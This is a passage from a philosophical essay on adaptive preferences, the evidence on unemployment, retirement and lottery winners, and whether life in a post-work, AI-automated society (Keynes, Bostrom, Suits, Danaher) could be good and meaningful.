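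The economist Amartya Sen wrote about people who have been poor for so long that they want only what seems attainable. A theory that measures well-being by satisfied desires will make their lives look better than they are. Sen cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers reported being ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows were generally more deprived. The answers were about health rather than desires, but they suggest that some people come to expect very little.

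In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water and apparently felt no anger about it. After a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they began to demand water and electricity. If a life is judged by how well its desires are satisfied, the programme may at first have made theirs worse. Nussbaum thinks this shows what is wrong with judging lives that way. She doesn't always object when people adjust their desires to what is possible, since children who give up wanting to fly like birds are probably better off. To tell the cases apart, she uses a list of things everyone should be able to do, such as live in good health and take part in politics.

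Desires shaped by deprivation still count. If one of these women wanted a sewing machine only because she had never thought of going to university, the machine would still do her good. But we can't conclude from her modest desires that a sewing machine is all anyone owes her.

### Education, consolation and cure

Parents who read to their children hope to make them love books. Friends try to help a disappointed man want something else, and doctors help smokers lose their craving. All of them change people's desires, and few of us would call any of it manipulation.

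Consent is part of the explanation. Heathwood describes a smoker who resolves to quit, endures a month of almost constant craving and is grateful when it stops. The smoker chose this change, but forcing the Brand-New Life on him would override his choice. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* argues that forcing such a change on a person would also be worse for him, judged by the attitudes he would otherwise have kept. If the change were better for him, a rule against imposing it would deny him a benefit.

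But small children can't consent to most of their upbringing, and adults may consent for bad reasons. Hemmerich imagines Beth, a prisoner who longs to be free and could probably escape through a secret tunnel. A fellow inmate offers her a pill that is certain to remove the longing forever. She might agree to take it after a bad night, but her agreement would not make the prison any more acceptable.

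How people come to want something matters too. Yu observes that we don't mind coming to love classical music because our friends play it, but would be uneasy if a drug had caused the change. He leaves open whether this unease is justified. Whether the person can judge what she is being offered and turn it down seems more important than whether a drug is involved. Propaganda can manipulate people with words alone, and a drug that dulls a smoker's craving may help him do what he has already decided to do. A teacher who plays Mozart to his pupils lets them judge the music for themselves, and some will still prefer pop. The nurses in *Brave New World* condition infants with electric shocks, which the infants can neither judge nor refuse. Parents do train toddlers to share before the toddlers can understand why, but a decent upbringing leaves them able to question it later.

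That suggests looking at the result of changing a desire. A child who learns to love reading can pick up books that contradict her parents, and the former smoker can get through a morning without a cigarette. Parfit's addict, however, has to carry her drug wherever she goes. But a good result can't justify every method, or it would be acceptable for a government to secretly drug the water supply to make people love reading.

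If a person is later glad that somebody changed her, that doesn't settle whether the change was good for her. In Parfit's example, he stays at home to read *King Lear* and never regrets missing a party, but he would never have regretted going to the party either. If being glad of a choice proved it was the better one, each evening would have been better than the other, which is impossible. Later approval is even weaker evidence when the treatment itself produces it, as the complacency pill does. Regret is stronger evidence. Parfit expects his addict always to regret the addiction, and a treatment that people regret even after it has reshaped their desires has probably gone wrong.

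Consolation also raises the question of whether anyone could have satisfied the original desire. Yu describes a man who badly wants to be taller. Nothing can make him grow, so he has good reason to learn to want the height he has, and a friend who helped him do so would be kind. Beth's desire is different because somebody could unlock the door. If her jailer gave her the pill, he would be avoiding the need to justify her imprisonment.

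In a post-scarcity society, the temptation to change people's desires would be greatest where goods were still scarce. Two billionaires can't both own the longest yacht, and helping one of them to take an interest in something else would be like consoling a man about his height. A pill that stopped people from wanting a say in how they were governed would be more like a jailer making a prisoner content with his cell. The owners of the machines could give people that say by sharing power, but they would have an obvious motive to remove the desire for it instead.

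## A society in which nobody has to work

A society could also leave people's desires as they are and free them from having to earn a living. This sounds harmless compared with a complacency pill, and people who dislike their jobs might welcome it. The economist John Maynard Keynes expected something close to it by about 2030, and the prospect worried him.

### Keynes's fear of leisure

Writing during a slump, Keynes (1930) predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* that living standards in "progressive countries" would rise between fourfold and eightfold in a hundred years, if there were no important wars and no important increase in population. This takes growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. People would then be able to meet their "absolute" needs, which they feel whatever their neighbours have. The desire to outdo the neighbours might be insatiable, but he thought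 most people would turn their energies to other things.

The essay is best known for its fifteen-hour week. Keynes proposed this mainly to spare people from idleness, though readers often take it as an estimate of how much work the economy would still need. He believed that nature and long habit had fitted people for the struggle to survive, and that for ages to come "everybody will need to do some work if he is to be contented". He therefore wanted to share the remaining work as widely as possible, and thought three hours a day would satisfy most people.

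Without such measures he expected something like a general nervous breakdown. He pointed to the wives of well-off men in England and America, who no longer had their traditional tasks because of their wealth and couldn't find anything they enjoyed more. He also thought that most rich people with an independent income but no duties or ties had failed disastrously to live well. These are his impressions of a small class. The wives may also have suffered more from a lack of choice than from leisure, because in 1930 many employers dismissed women when they married.

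Keynes was more hopeful about the long run. He mocked "purposive" people, who care only about the remote results of what they do. In his example, such a man loves his cat's kittens instead of his cat, and even the kittens only for the sake of their own kittens. Keynes thought that once money mattered less, people would come to admire those who could enjoy things directly.

### Why the working week stayed long

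Incomes in Britain and the United States have risen roughly as much as Keynes predicted, but working hours have fallen much less. Full-time employees interviewed in Berlin and Magdeburg for *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day* (Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues, 2009) worked an average of 41.5 hours a week.

Suppose a man worked 48 hours a week in 1930, and a worker in the same trade now produces five times as much per hour. If pay has kept up with output, the modern worker could have the 1930 standard of living for less than ten hours a week. Fifteen hours would give him about one and a half times the 1930 income, and forty hours would give him more than four times as much. Most people have ended up with something like the forty-hour option.

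Working hours stopped falling in the 1980s. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames the distribution of income, because the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then. A cleaner whose pay has barely risen can't afford a shorter week, however productive the economy is. But this doesn't explain why those who received the gains kept working long hours. Many surgeons and lawyers could live comfortably on half their pay, but few work half the hours.

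People still work more than the fifteen hours a week Keynes predicted, partly because they kept finding things to buy, including some they wanted for status. Pecchi and Piga's *Revisiting Keynes* describes the society he imagined as one that had lost the desire to consume for the sake of consuming. Another reason is that few good jobs are offered at fifteen hours a week. A solicitor who asks for those hours may have to give up interesting cases and any hope of promotion, as well as income. Many people may also work long hours because they would miss their jobs.

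### Promises of optional work

Keynes imagined that everyone would still do a little work, but some technologists now promise that nobody will have to. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) quotes Elon Musk telling Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, "There will come a point where no job is needed". Musk added that people would then have trouble finding meaning in life. Tamay Besiroglu, a founder of Mechanize, has said the company aims to automate the whole economy as fast as possible. Both men have companies to promote, so their statements are better evidence of their ambitions than of what will happen.

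Many Americans don't welcome the idea of a society in which nobody has to work. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 of them about a world in which machines do almost all paid work, and 67 per cent said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Ramamurti, in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, reports that younger people and non-voters were more likely than others to welcome the freedom to pursue their interests, but fewer than 30 per cent of either group did. Respondents also preferred a guaranteed job to a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. In a Gallup survey for Carnegie Corporation of New York (2026), 92 per cent of Republicans and 55 per cent of Democrats thought it better to offer unemployed people paid work than simply to raise their benefits.

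These people live in a society where a job pays the rent and gives them an answer when strangers ask what they do. Some may also have doubted that they would receive the free income. Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026) reports that when voters were asked an open-ended question about what people should do if AI takes over more work, common answers were caring for others and skilled trades. Many of them were imagining different jobs rather than no jobs. People who have already stopped working can give better evidence of life without a job.

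### What unemployment does to people

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind, brings together much of this evidence. It compares unemployed people with retirees, lottery winners, financially dependent spouses and citizens of the Gulf states. The researchers favoured studies that followed people over time or used events such as factory closures, but they selected the studies by judgement and don't claim to have covered everything.

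Unemployment makes people much less satisfied with their lives, but has less effect on their mood from hour to hour. Knabe and his colleagues asked 366 full-time employees and 348 long-term unemployed people to write a diary of the previous day and rate their feelings during each activity from 0 to 10. They scored each activity by subtracting the average rating of the bad feelings from the average rating of the good ones, then averaged these scores over the waking day, weighting each activity by the time it took.

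The results were almost identical, at 4.23 for the employed and 4.24 for the unemployed. But when the same people rated their lives as a whole, the employed averaged 7.1 out of 10 and the unemployed 4.6.

Two effects had cancelled out over the day. Unemployed people felt worse than employed people doing the same thing. Watching television, for instance, scored 4.4 for the unemployed and 5.3 for the employed. If the employed had kept their timetable but felt as bad as the unemployed during their leisure and chores, their score for the day would have dropped to 3.78. But the unemployed had more time for pleasant activities. Work was the least enjoyable activity for the employed, at 2.7, while socialising scored 6.7. Hoang and Knabe later found in British data that the unemployed enjoyed their days slightly more than the employed on average.

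Whether the unemployed Germans were worse off therefore depends partly on one's theory of well-being. A hedonist who trusts the diaries would say their lives were going about as well as anyone else's, while someone who gives weight to how people judge their own lives would say they were doing far worse. Their households had an average of €888 a month to live on, compared with €2,974 for the employed, so money explains part of the gap in satisfaction. But Chan and colleagues report that unemployment lowers well-being by more than the lost income can explain, and that its effects usually get worse the longer it lasts.

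Losing a job can also be dangerous. In *Effect of job loss due to plant closure on mortality and hospitalization*, Browning and Heinesen (2012) used Danish records to compare men who lost steady full-time jobs when their workplaces closed with men whose workplaces stayed open, giving most weight to those most similar in age, health and work history. A closure takes away the jobs of healthy and unhealthy workers alike, so poor health is less likely to explain the job loss.

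According to Chan and colleagues, the displaced men's risk of death was 79 per cent higher in the year they lost their jobs and 11 per cent higher after twenty years. If 20 men in 10,000 would otherwise have died in that first year, about 36 did. In an earlier version of the study, Browning and Heinesen (2011) gave the increases as 84 and 10 per cent. The 10 per cent figure covers the whole twenty years, so a man's risk was not necessarily still 10 per cent higher in the twentieth year.

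Suicide, alcohol-related disease and traffic accidents contributed to the extra deaths, but cancer did not. Since there was little reason to expect job loss to cause cancer quickly, this suggests that the two groups of men were fairly well matched. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), by Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter, found a similar pattern among long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania. Their death rates were 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs, and still 10 to 15 per cent higher twenty years later. If that increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at forty would die a year to a year and a half sooner.

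These results give a strong reason to fear a badly managed transition. They are weaker evidence about an established post-scarcity society, because the men had lost income, and often their plans for the future, while most people around them kept their jobs.

### What a job provides besides money

The psychologist Marie Jahoda argued in 1981 that employment has five benefits that aren't the reason people take jobs. It structures the day, brings people into contact with others, gives them status and an identity, keeps them active, and lets them share in a purpose larger than their own. She thought unemployed people suffer mainly because they lose these benefits. Another psychologist, David Fryer, replied that losing their income hurts them most, because people without money can't plan or do much about their future.

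A post-scarcity society would replace the income from work, but not necessarily anything else that work provides. If Fryer is right, that would remove most of the harm of being out of work, but if Jahoda is right, people could still feel almost as bad as the unemployed do now, even with a generous payment to everyone.

Peter Creed and Sharon Macintyre tested both ideas on unemployed Australians and found some truth in each. Financial strain was the best predictor of distress. A lack of status, structure or shared purpose also predicted it, but a lack of social contact or regular activity did not. The researchers surveyed people at only one point in time, so they can't establish what caused what. For example, someone who is already depressed may stop structuring her day.

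Other research also suggests that jobs matter less for companionship than many people suppose. In some European studies, unemployed people were more likely than others to have very active social lives. They do give up clubs and expensive outings, but apparently because they are short of money, a problem that abundance could solve.

Money and public support reduce the damage from losing a job. In one comparison reported by Chan and colleagues, workplace closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger welfare states. Europeans also have different attitudes to work, so support may not explain the whole gap. But within the United States, too, unemployment has a smaller effect on suicide when unemployment benefits are more generous.

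People can get some of the hidden benefits of work without a paid job. Older people who volunteer tend to have better health and a stronger sense of purpose, and studies find benefits from as little as an hour or two a week. A woman who runs a food bank on Tuesdays has somewhere to be and people who would notice if she stayed at home. Caring for family is a less reliable source of these benefits. Looking after a grandchild now and then generally goes with better mental health, but being the child's main carer often wears people out.

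Guaranteed jobs are another possibility. During the Depression, the US government employed young men in the Civilian Conservation Corps to plant trees and do other environmental work. A study by Anna Aizer and colleagues found that taking part lengthened their lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6 per cent. The trees were useful, however. If machines could plant every tree better, the job would still get people out of bed, but they might struggle to believe they were contributing anything.

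### Lottery winners and retirees

Lottery winners are the closest we have to people in a post-work society, since a large enough prize removes the need to earn. In American and Swedish studies, between 85 and 89 per cent of winners kept working. The average prize in the Swedish study was just under $400,000, which isn't enough for most people to live on for decades. But the average prize in one American study was $7.2 million, and $5.2 million among those who kept working. Winners were more likely to keep working if they had rewarding jobs or saw work as central to who they were.

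Many winners used the money to get more freedom within their jobs. Some Swedes took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time, and others reduced their hours. Over their lifetimes, winners work less and give up earnings worth about 11 per cent of their prize. This fits Keynes's guess that people would want some work even when they didn't need it, but it doesn't support his figure of fifteen hours a week.

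The lottery winners' decision to keep working also shows that people value a job for more than how it feels at the time, since work scored so badly in the German diaries. But their work was still needed. A nurse who wins the lottery and stays on her ward knows that her patients would be worse off without her. We can't infer from her choice whether she would still go in if a machine could look after them better.

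Retirees show that people can be content without a job. Over 90 per cent of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. The psychologist Mo Wang followed people through retirement and found that well-being hardly changed for about 70 per cent of them. It fell and then recovered for about 25 per cent, and improved for about 5 per cent, often because they had left stressful or unhappy jobs. He found no group whose well-being fell permanently. His samples included only people who survived for about eight years after retiring, so they may have left out the people retirement harmed most.

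The main harm from not working seems to be a loss of mental sharpness. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared countries with different retirement policies. If one country encourages people to retire at sixty and another at sixty-five, the difference in how many people in their early sixties work is partly due to policy rather than failing memory. They found that early retirement led to a significant drop in cognitive ability, and later studies in Britain and the United States had similar results. Retirees also lose a little of their sense of purpose on average, but people who leave physically demanding jobs with little autonomy often gain some.

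A society could respond to both problems without keeping everyone employed. Learning a language or managing a theatre company may exercise the mind as much as an office job does, and hobbies seem to protect older people somewhat. But healthier people are also more likely to take up hobbies, so hobbies may protect people less than they appear to.

Retirement goes much worse for people who didn't want it. Between 20 and 30 per cent of retirees say that circumstances such as illness or redundancy forced them out, and their physical and mental well-being is lower than that of people who chose to retire, even after researchers allow for differences in health and income. Choice also matters for mothers. In one study, those who stayed at home but wanted a job had the poorest adjustment, worse even than those who would rather have been at home but worked because they needed the money.

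Chan and her colleagues conclude that choice matters more than whether someone works. If so, promises that work will be optional deserve some suspicion, because work is optional only for someone who can get it. In a society in which nobody has to work, there may also be nobody willing to pay for human work. A carpenter who wanted to keep earning his living would then be like someone forced to retire on a generous pension.

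He could still make tables for his friends, but that may not be enough if what he wanted was to have customers who needed them, rather than just to make tables.

### When everybody stops at once

All these groups live in societies where most working-age adults are expected to have a job. Much of the harm of unemployment may come from not meeting that expectation. A review of 29 studies found that unemployment was associated with a larger loss of well-being in countries with a stronger norm that people ought to work.

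The clearest evidence comes from people who go straight from unemployment to retirement. In a German study by Clemens Hetschko and colleagues, they became significantly more satisfied with their lives, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. They had gained little except the ability to call themselves retired, which is more respectable than being unemployed. Research across Europe found a 23 per cent fall in depression when unemployed people passed their country's early retirement age, again without much change in income or social life.

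If everyone stopped working, nobody would have employed neighbours to feel inferior to. British research gives this some support. Unemployment did less psychological harm to people whose partner was also out of work, or who lived in a region where many others of the same sex were unemployed. But the Danish closures reduced men's survival more where local unemployment was high. Perhaps unemployment was less shameful there but also harder to escape, and a post-scarcity society would remove most of the reasons to escape it.

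In the German diaries, unemployed people's extra free time on weekdays made up for their feeling worse, but on Sundays, when the employed were free too, the employed felt better. In a post-work society, everyone would be free every day. If people then felt as the employed do now on their days off, they would be considerably happier than either group is today. They would gain much less if unemployed people are sad because they have lost structure or purpose, rather than because of the stigma.

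In the early 1930s Jahoda helped to study Marienthal, an Austrian village where most families had nobody in work after the textile factory closed. The villagers had far more time to read, but they borrowed fewer books from the library. They were also very poor and did not know when their situation would end, so Marienthal shows that shared unemployment can be miserable, but not that shared leisure would be.

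Retirees are better off, but their contentment may not carry over to a society without work either. Many people think of retirement as a reward for years of work, and someone born into such a society would never have earned it. Retirees have also had decades to acquire skills, friends and a sense of who they are, often through their jobs. A twenty-year-old who never expects to have a career would have to get these things some other way. Aristocrats did, though Keynes didn't think they did it well, and they had servants to compare themselves with.

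The norm could fade, as other norms have. The transition would be harder, when machines have replaced some people but others still have careers. The philosopher John Danaher has argued that people can find excellence, community and status in voluntary activities, and that work is on balance bad for them. Scripter replies that the existence of other sources of meaning doesn't make up for losing the ones someone has built a life around.

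He has a point about a typesetter who loses his trade at fifty-five. A choir may give the typesetter company and something to be good at, but it won't continue the work he has done for thirty years. His grandchildren would have no such loss. This counts against moving to a post-work society quickly, but it is a poor argument against living in one. Danaher's case is therefore stronger for people who grow up in such a society, provided that it has choirs or similar groups for them to join.

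### Living on what others provide

People who don't work depend on others for food and housing. This dependence may not show up in evidence on contentment, because they may be perfectly happy as long as the supply continues.

Gulf governments used oil revenue to give many citizens secure, well-paid public jobs with light duties. In 2001 most of these states employed more than 60 per cent of their national workforce in such jobs, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90 per cent. Across Arab countries, public employees report being happier than private ones. Young people often preferred to wait for a government post rather than take a private job. Public employees may be happier because of the work itself, or because of the pay and security that come with it.

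When oil prices fell in the 2010s, the arrangement became harder to sustain. Governments tried to move citizens into private-sector jobs, but many had come to expect higher wages than private companies would pay. Some states also cut subsidies on necessities. Citizens had lived well under the arrangement but had little control over its terms, and when people protested, the authorities often responded with repression.

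Marriage is a smaller example. Research suggests that having their own money helps women leave unhappy marriages but doesn't make satisfied wives more likely to leave. When couples divorce after fifty, women's standard of living falls by an average of 45 per cent and men's by 21 per cent, largely because many of the women had given up paid work to raise children. A wife with no income and a generous husband may not realise how financially vulnerable she is until he leaves, perhaps after thirty years.

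According to the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, she was unfree the whole time. Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere in your life as they please. A slave whose kind master never gives an unwelcome order is still unfree, because he depends on the master staying kind. He may also learn to flatter the master and avoid subjects that annoy him. The same would be true of people who lived on the goodwill of a family that owned all the machines.

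One objection is that everyone depends on other people. City-dwellers rely on farmers, and most employees rely on a boss who can dismiss them. So work doesn't always protect people from domination, and a secure income could reduce it. A waitress who didn't need her wages could quit if her manager bullied her, much as lottery winners use their money to demand better terms.

On Pettit's definition, people who depend on others for support are not dominated if they can enforce their claim to it. A pensioner with a legal right to her pension, courts to protect it and a vote depends on the state, but no official can cut her off because he dislikes her. If the same payment were a gift from the owner of a robot factory, he could stop it for that reason. A hedonist might also argue that domination doesn't harm people who never feel its effects, but that argument concerns well-being rather than justice.

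Legal rights are hard to protect without bargaining power, which people have often gained through their work. A general strike, for example, would achieve nothing in a country where nobody worked. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that machines designed to replace people, rather than help them do new things, weaken workers' bargaining position and concentrate power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this worry to whole societies. It argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As machines take over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and this can happen without anyone planning it.

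Some people do well without labour to withhold. Pensioners in rich democracies receive large payments because they vote and because younger people care about them or expect to grow old themselves. But pensioners live among workers on whom the state still relies. Norway stayed democratic after becoming rich from oil, but it already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil. These cases suggest that people can keep their power after their labour stops being useful if they have secured it beforehand.

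Ownership might help. If every citizen owned an equal share of the robots and AI systems, which was the most popular arrangement in the Blue Rose poll, each person would have an income by right. But a government could cancel the shares, so people would also need some control over the government and over whoever ran the machines. They would have a better chance of getting both while employers still needed their work.

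## A world in which human effort is never needed

A woman with a secure share in the machines would still have plenty to do. She might run to stay fit, study to learn things, and bring up her children because they need someone to raise them. Retirees have these uses for their effort too, and most stay content without a job. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks what would happen if technology made this effort unnecessary as well.

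### The end of exercise, study and childcare

Bostrom thinks people could cope with losing their jobs if they learned to use their leisure well. Hammerton finds this part of the book persuasive and describes a culture that encourages hobbies, sport, conversation and the arts. Bostrom gives historical precedents for such a culture.

Deep redundancy would also remove the practical reasons for many hobbies. If tiny robots kept people fit and brain edits taught them languages, anyone who still swam or studied would need a reason other than fitness or fluency.

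Bostrom extends the point to bringing up children. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, calls this one of the book's most memorable passages. A machine could teach a child to read without ever losing patience. If her father sometimes snaps at her, it might be selfish of him to insist on teaching her himself. Lederman is not sure Bostrom is right, because much of the care people give each other meets small needs, and its value may outweigh the fact that a robot would do it better.

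Whether a parent should do a task that a machine could do better probably depends on what is at stake. A father who insisted on setting his daughter's broken arm when a surgeon was available would be putting his own wishes before her health, but he does her no harm if he makes her breakfast and burns the toast. She may also want his attention, which no machine can supply.

### Pleasure, beauty and invented tasks

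Bostrom still expects life after deep redundancy to go well. In Hammerton's summary, people might lack meaning but would have much to make up for it, including intense pleasure, experiences of "heartrending beauty", and enhanced minds with which to appreciate them. They needn't be passive, because an AI could design tasks that challenged them. Bostrom calls this "artificial purpose".

An artificial purpose has to rule out shortcuts. If a woman's goal is to cross the Alps on foot, flying over them doesn't count and nobody can do the walking for her, so her effort is needed. But she can give up whenever she likes without letting anybody down, whereas a doctor's patients need her whether or not she wants to keep working. This makes a hobby more relaxing than a job, but less likely to motivate someone through a bad year.

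Some people would still ask what the point of living in such a world was, and Bostrom turns to philosophers who have written about meaning in life. One of the best known, Thaddeus Metz, holds that a meaningful life involves orienting oneself towards the good in a way that produces value. According to Hammerton, Bostrom concedes that life in deep utopia would not be meaningful in this sense, because people whose efforts are redundant can no longer produce value.

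Bostrom may be conceding too much, because people can accomplish something even if it would have happened without them. If one lifeguard pulls out a drowning boy whom another would have rescued a few seconds later, the first lifeguard still saved him. In the same way, people in deep utopia could cook dinners and cheer up their friends, and the results would be their own doing. But the first lifeguard would be wrong to push the second aside if the second were a much stronger swimmer. Likewise, people would have to stand back where a lot was at stake and machines were more reliable.

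Bostrom himself answers that producing good isn't necessary for meaning. A virtuous person can orient herself towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and deep utopia would give her more good to appreciate than the present world does. He builds this into a theory he calls "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose".

In deep utopia, loving justice seems worth something even if one never acts on it. A woman who loved justice but never acted on it today might not have an especially meaningful life, but she would be failing people she could help, and in deep utopia there would be no such people. It is less clear that caring about the right things is worth as much as what a nurse does when she relieves real pain.

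Hammerton complains that Bostrom never explains how to weigh a loss of meaning against a gain in pleasure and beauty. Some invented figures show that the weighting can decide which life is better. Suppose a nurse's life today scores 3 for the quality of its experiences and 6 for meaning, while a life in deep utopia scores 10 for experiences and 2 for meaning. If a unit of meaning is worth *w* units of experience, the nurse's life is worth 3 + 6*w* and the utopian's is worth 10 + 2*w*. The utopian has the better life if *w* is below 1.75, and the nurse does if it is above 1.75. Hammerton also notes that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend his theory of meaning against its rivals, so someone who agreed with Metz might put the utopian's score for meaning close to zero.

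### Suits's utopia of games

The philosopher Bernard Suits described a similar society in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue whose hero is the insect in Aesop's fable who plays all summer and dies in the winter. Readers know the book best for its definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, also quotes a longer version with four parts, for which Suits coined terms from the Latin word for play:

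- The *prelusory goal* is a result that people can describe without mentioning the game. In golf, it is that the ball is in the hole.
- The *lusory means* are the ways of reaching the goal that the rules permit, such as hitting the ball with a club.
- The *constitutive rules* forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones. Golfers may not carry the ball to the hole and drop it in.
- The *lusory attitude* is the player's acceptance of the rules just because they make the activity possible.

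A surgeon also follows rules that slow her down, such as scrubbing her hands. She isn't playing a game, because she accepts those rules to prevent infection.

In Suits's utopia, people control machines by thought, and the machines supply yachts, diamonds and mansions on request. The New Statesman (2019) adds to the list an ideal sexual partner and a complete scientific understanding of the universe. From there, his argument goes roughly like this:

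1. People work for the sake of something else, and in utopia machines already supply everything that work could bring about.
2. So anyone who builds a house by hand there is choosing a harder way when an easier one is available.
3. Someone who chooses the harder way for the sake of the activity is playing a game.
4. A life without effort is not worth living.
5. So games are what make life in utopia worth living.

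The second step is doubtful for some activities. A machine could produce the sound of a cello more easily than a cellist can, but if she wants to play the cello, the machine doesn't make that easier. The fourth step also seems too strong. Suits himself allowed that some serious activities are ends in themselves, and gave the example of Aristotle contemplating the divine. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, whom Yorke quotes, accepts only that playing games is one good among many. Shelly Kagan doubts that games would be "a rich enough diet" to make life in utopia worth living.

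Suits himself thought that people with nothing left to conquer would despair, as Alexander the Great supposedly did. He expected some new arrivals in utopia to die or go mad from boredom, so he suggested letting them act out their old jobs for a while as "occupational methadone". Yorke replies that people might also learn to master their boredom, so games and suicide are not the only options.

*The Grasshopper* ends with a darker vision, which Mitchell quotes in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*. The utopians come to feel that their lives are "scarcely worth living" if they are merely games. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than houses built by computers, then ban the computers, and in time everyone believes that carpentry and science are necessary work again. Mitchell reads this as a comment on how people now divide work from play, rather than a forecast. Either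 way, the ending is awkward for the book's argument that games are the ideal form of life, because the utopians can bear that life only by forgetting that they are playing games.

A society could avoid this ending by never letting machines take over. In *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment* (2025), Cordasco and Véliz argue that this would not protect people's self-esteem. Someone whose job existed only because a law kept machines out of it would know that his contribution depended on the law. Suits's utopians avoid that knowledge only by deceiving themselves. Cordasco and Véliz instead recommend a life of play, or of pursuing excellence alongside machines.

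Yorke also objects that a utopia has to be intelligible to motivate people, and that Suits's is not, as John Danaher explains on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018). Suits says utopians will play marvellous games that nobody has yet thought of, but he can't describe them. This is a fair objection to the claim that a life of games is the best possible, since nobody can rank a life they can't picture. It matters less if the claim is only that people would find worthwhile things to do. People in 1800 couldn't have described a video game or a climbing wall, but they could sensibly have expected their descendants to find new ways of enjoying themselves.

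### Danaher and the achievement gap

Danaher is more confident than Suits that people could live well this way. His *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) argues against despair over losing the meaning people get from their jobs, and defends what he calls the ludic life. In an essay for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, he takes his main argument from Hurka. It doesn't matter in itself whether a ball is in a hole. If golf is worth playing, its value must lie in how players get the ball there, which takes skill, planning and the ability to recover from mistakes. These qualities are also good in a surgeon, but golfers can exercise them even when nobody needs treatment.

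But games might not replace the sense in which work lets people achieve things. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that achievement is a key part of what makes work meaningful, and that automation takes chances for it away from workers. On an influential account by the philosopher Gwen Bradford, people achieve something when they bring it about competently through a difficult process. A radiologist who spots a tumour that others missed has achieved something. If a program spots the tumour and she only clicks to confirm, the patient does just as well, but she has hardly achieved anything.

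In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) finds the thesis ambiguous and separates a weak claim, that such gaps may appear, from a stronger one. The distinction matters because the radiologist might find new achievements elsewhere in the hospital. In a post-instrumental world, she could not do so by being useful, because no job there would require her.

Games would still offer her difficulty. But many achievements at work are also valuable because of what they produce, and a round of golf produces nothing that anybody needs. Someone who regards the cured patient as part of her achievement can't get the same kind of achievement from golf, however hard the course is. Danaher can answer that games would still give her enough achievement. Many people already count running a marathon among the best things they have done, although it produced nothing useful.

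The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Work, Play, Reality* makes a different objection, that games may not be valuable mainly for achievement, as opposed to play itself. Two friends who have played tennis badly every Thursday for thirty years have achieved very little at it. If the games are good for them anyway, a utopia of games may not need to satisfy people's ambition.

Scientific research and art are harder to replace, because people value both doing them and the results. *All Play and No Work?* (2025) argues that AI could reduce people's incentives to do such work until humanity lost its skills, and that the mere existence of better machines would undermine the meaning of the work for those who continued. It rejects the retreat to games and concludes that there is some reason to slow AI down. The argument about meaning is more ambitious, because it implies that machines can make an activity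 less meaningful even when people remain free to pursue it.

### Chess, Go and a cure for cancer

Chess is a test of whether people keep doing things that machines do better. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, and any decent chess program can now beat every human player. Yet Lederman observes that chess has never been more popular. People also kept doing the high jump after they invented aeroplanes, and the Greeks ran races long after they had tamed horses.

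The reaction in Go was more troubled. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in the game's history, lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and later retired. He said that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Other professionals kept playing and apparently learned from the programs. In a study published in 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players and found that the players' decisions improved markedly after programs surpassed them.

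Lee and the players who stayed may have wanted different things. Players can still aim to beat human opponents, but no amount of practice will let them play Go better than the machines. *All Play and No Work?* is therefore right about some people, but the history of chess suggests that most players can accept that machines are stronger.

In a comment on Lederman's essay, Jason Polak objected that the high jump is a poor comparison for intellectual work, because spectators want to see a human jump, but people mostly care about a book or theorem as a product. He also thought that computers had made the world chess championship duller by making technical preparation more rewarding. Lederman replied that people might come to value the human activity in intellectual work too.

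*Creative destruction* (2026) suggests that buyers do not yet value a game more because a person made it. In its experimental market, games designed entirely by AI outperformed games by amateurs and professionals. Telling buyers which games were human-made, or that the money would go to the human designer, did not make them willing to pay more. The designers had enjoyed the work, taken pride in it, and expected their games to outsell the AI's. Imas found that people did value a human-made art print more when it was the only copy. This may be because the owner of a print cares where it came from, while someone who buys a game mainly wants to play it. The designers could still make games for themselves and their friends, but they would have to give up the idea that strangers preferred their games to the AI's.

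Medical research would lose its purpose as well as its customers. Suppose a scientist has spent twenty years looking for a cure for a cancer, and a machine finds one. She could refuse to read the answer and go on looking, as people refuse to look up the solution to a crossword. She would be playing one of Suits's games, and it might be a very good one. But she took up the research to cure people, and now no patient needs her to finish it. It would be monstrous to delay the machine so that she could find the cure first.

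Lederman argues that losing the chance to discover things is not in itself a disaster. He imagines learning that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming. This would not make Fleming's life any worse, because his discovery mattered for the suffering it prevented, not for being first. That seems right about being first, but it gives little comfort to the cancer researcher. Fleming's patients still needed treatment despite the aliens' discovery, while the machine has already treated hers.

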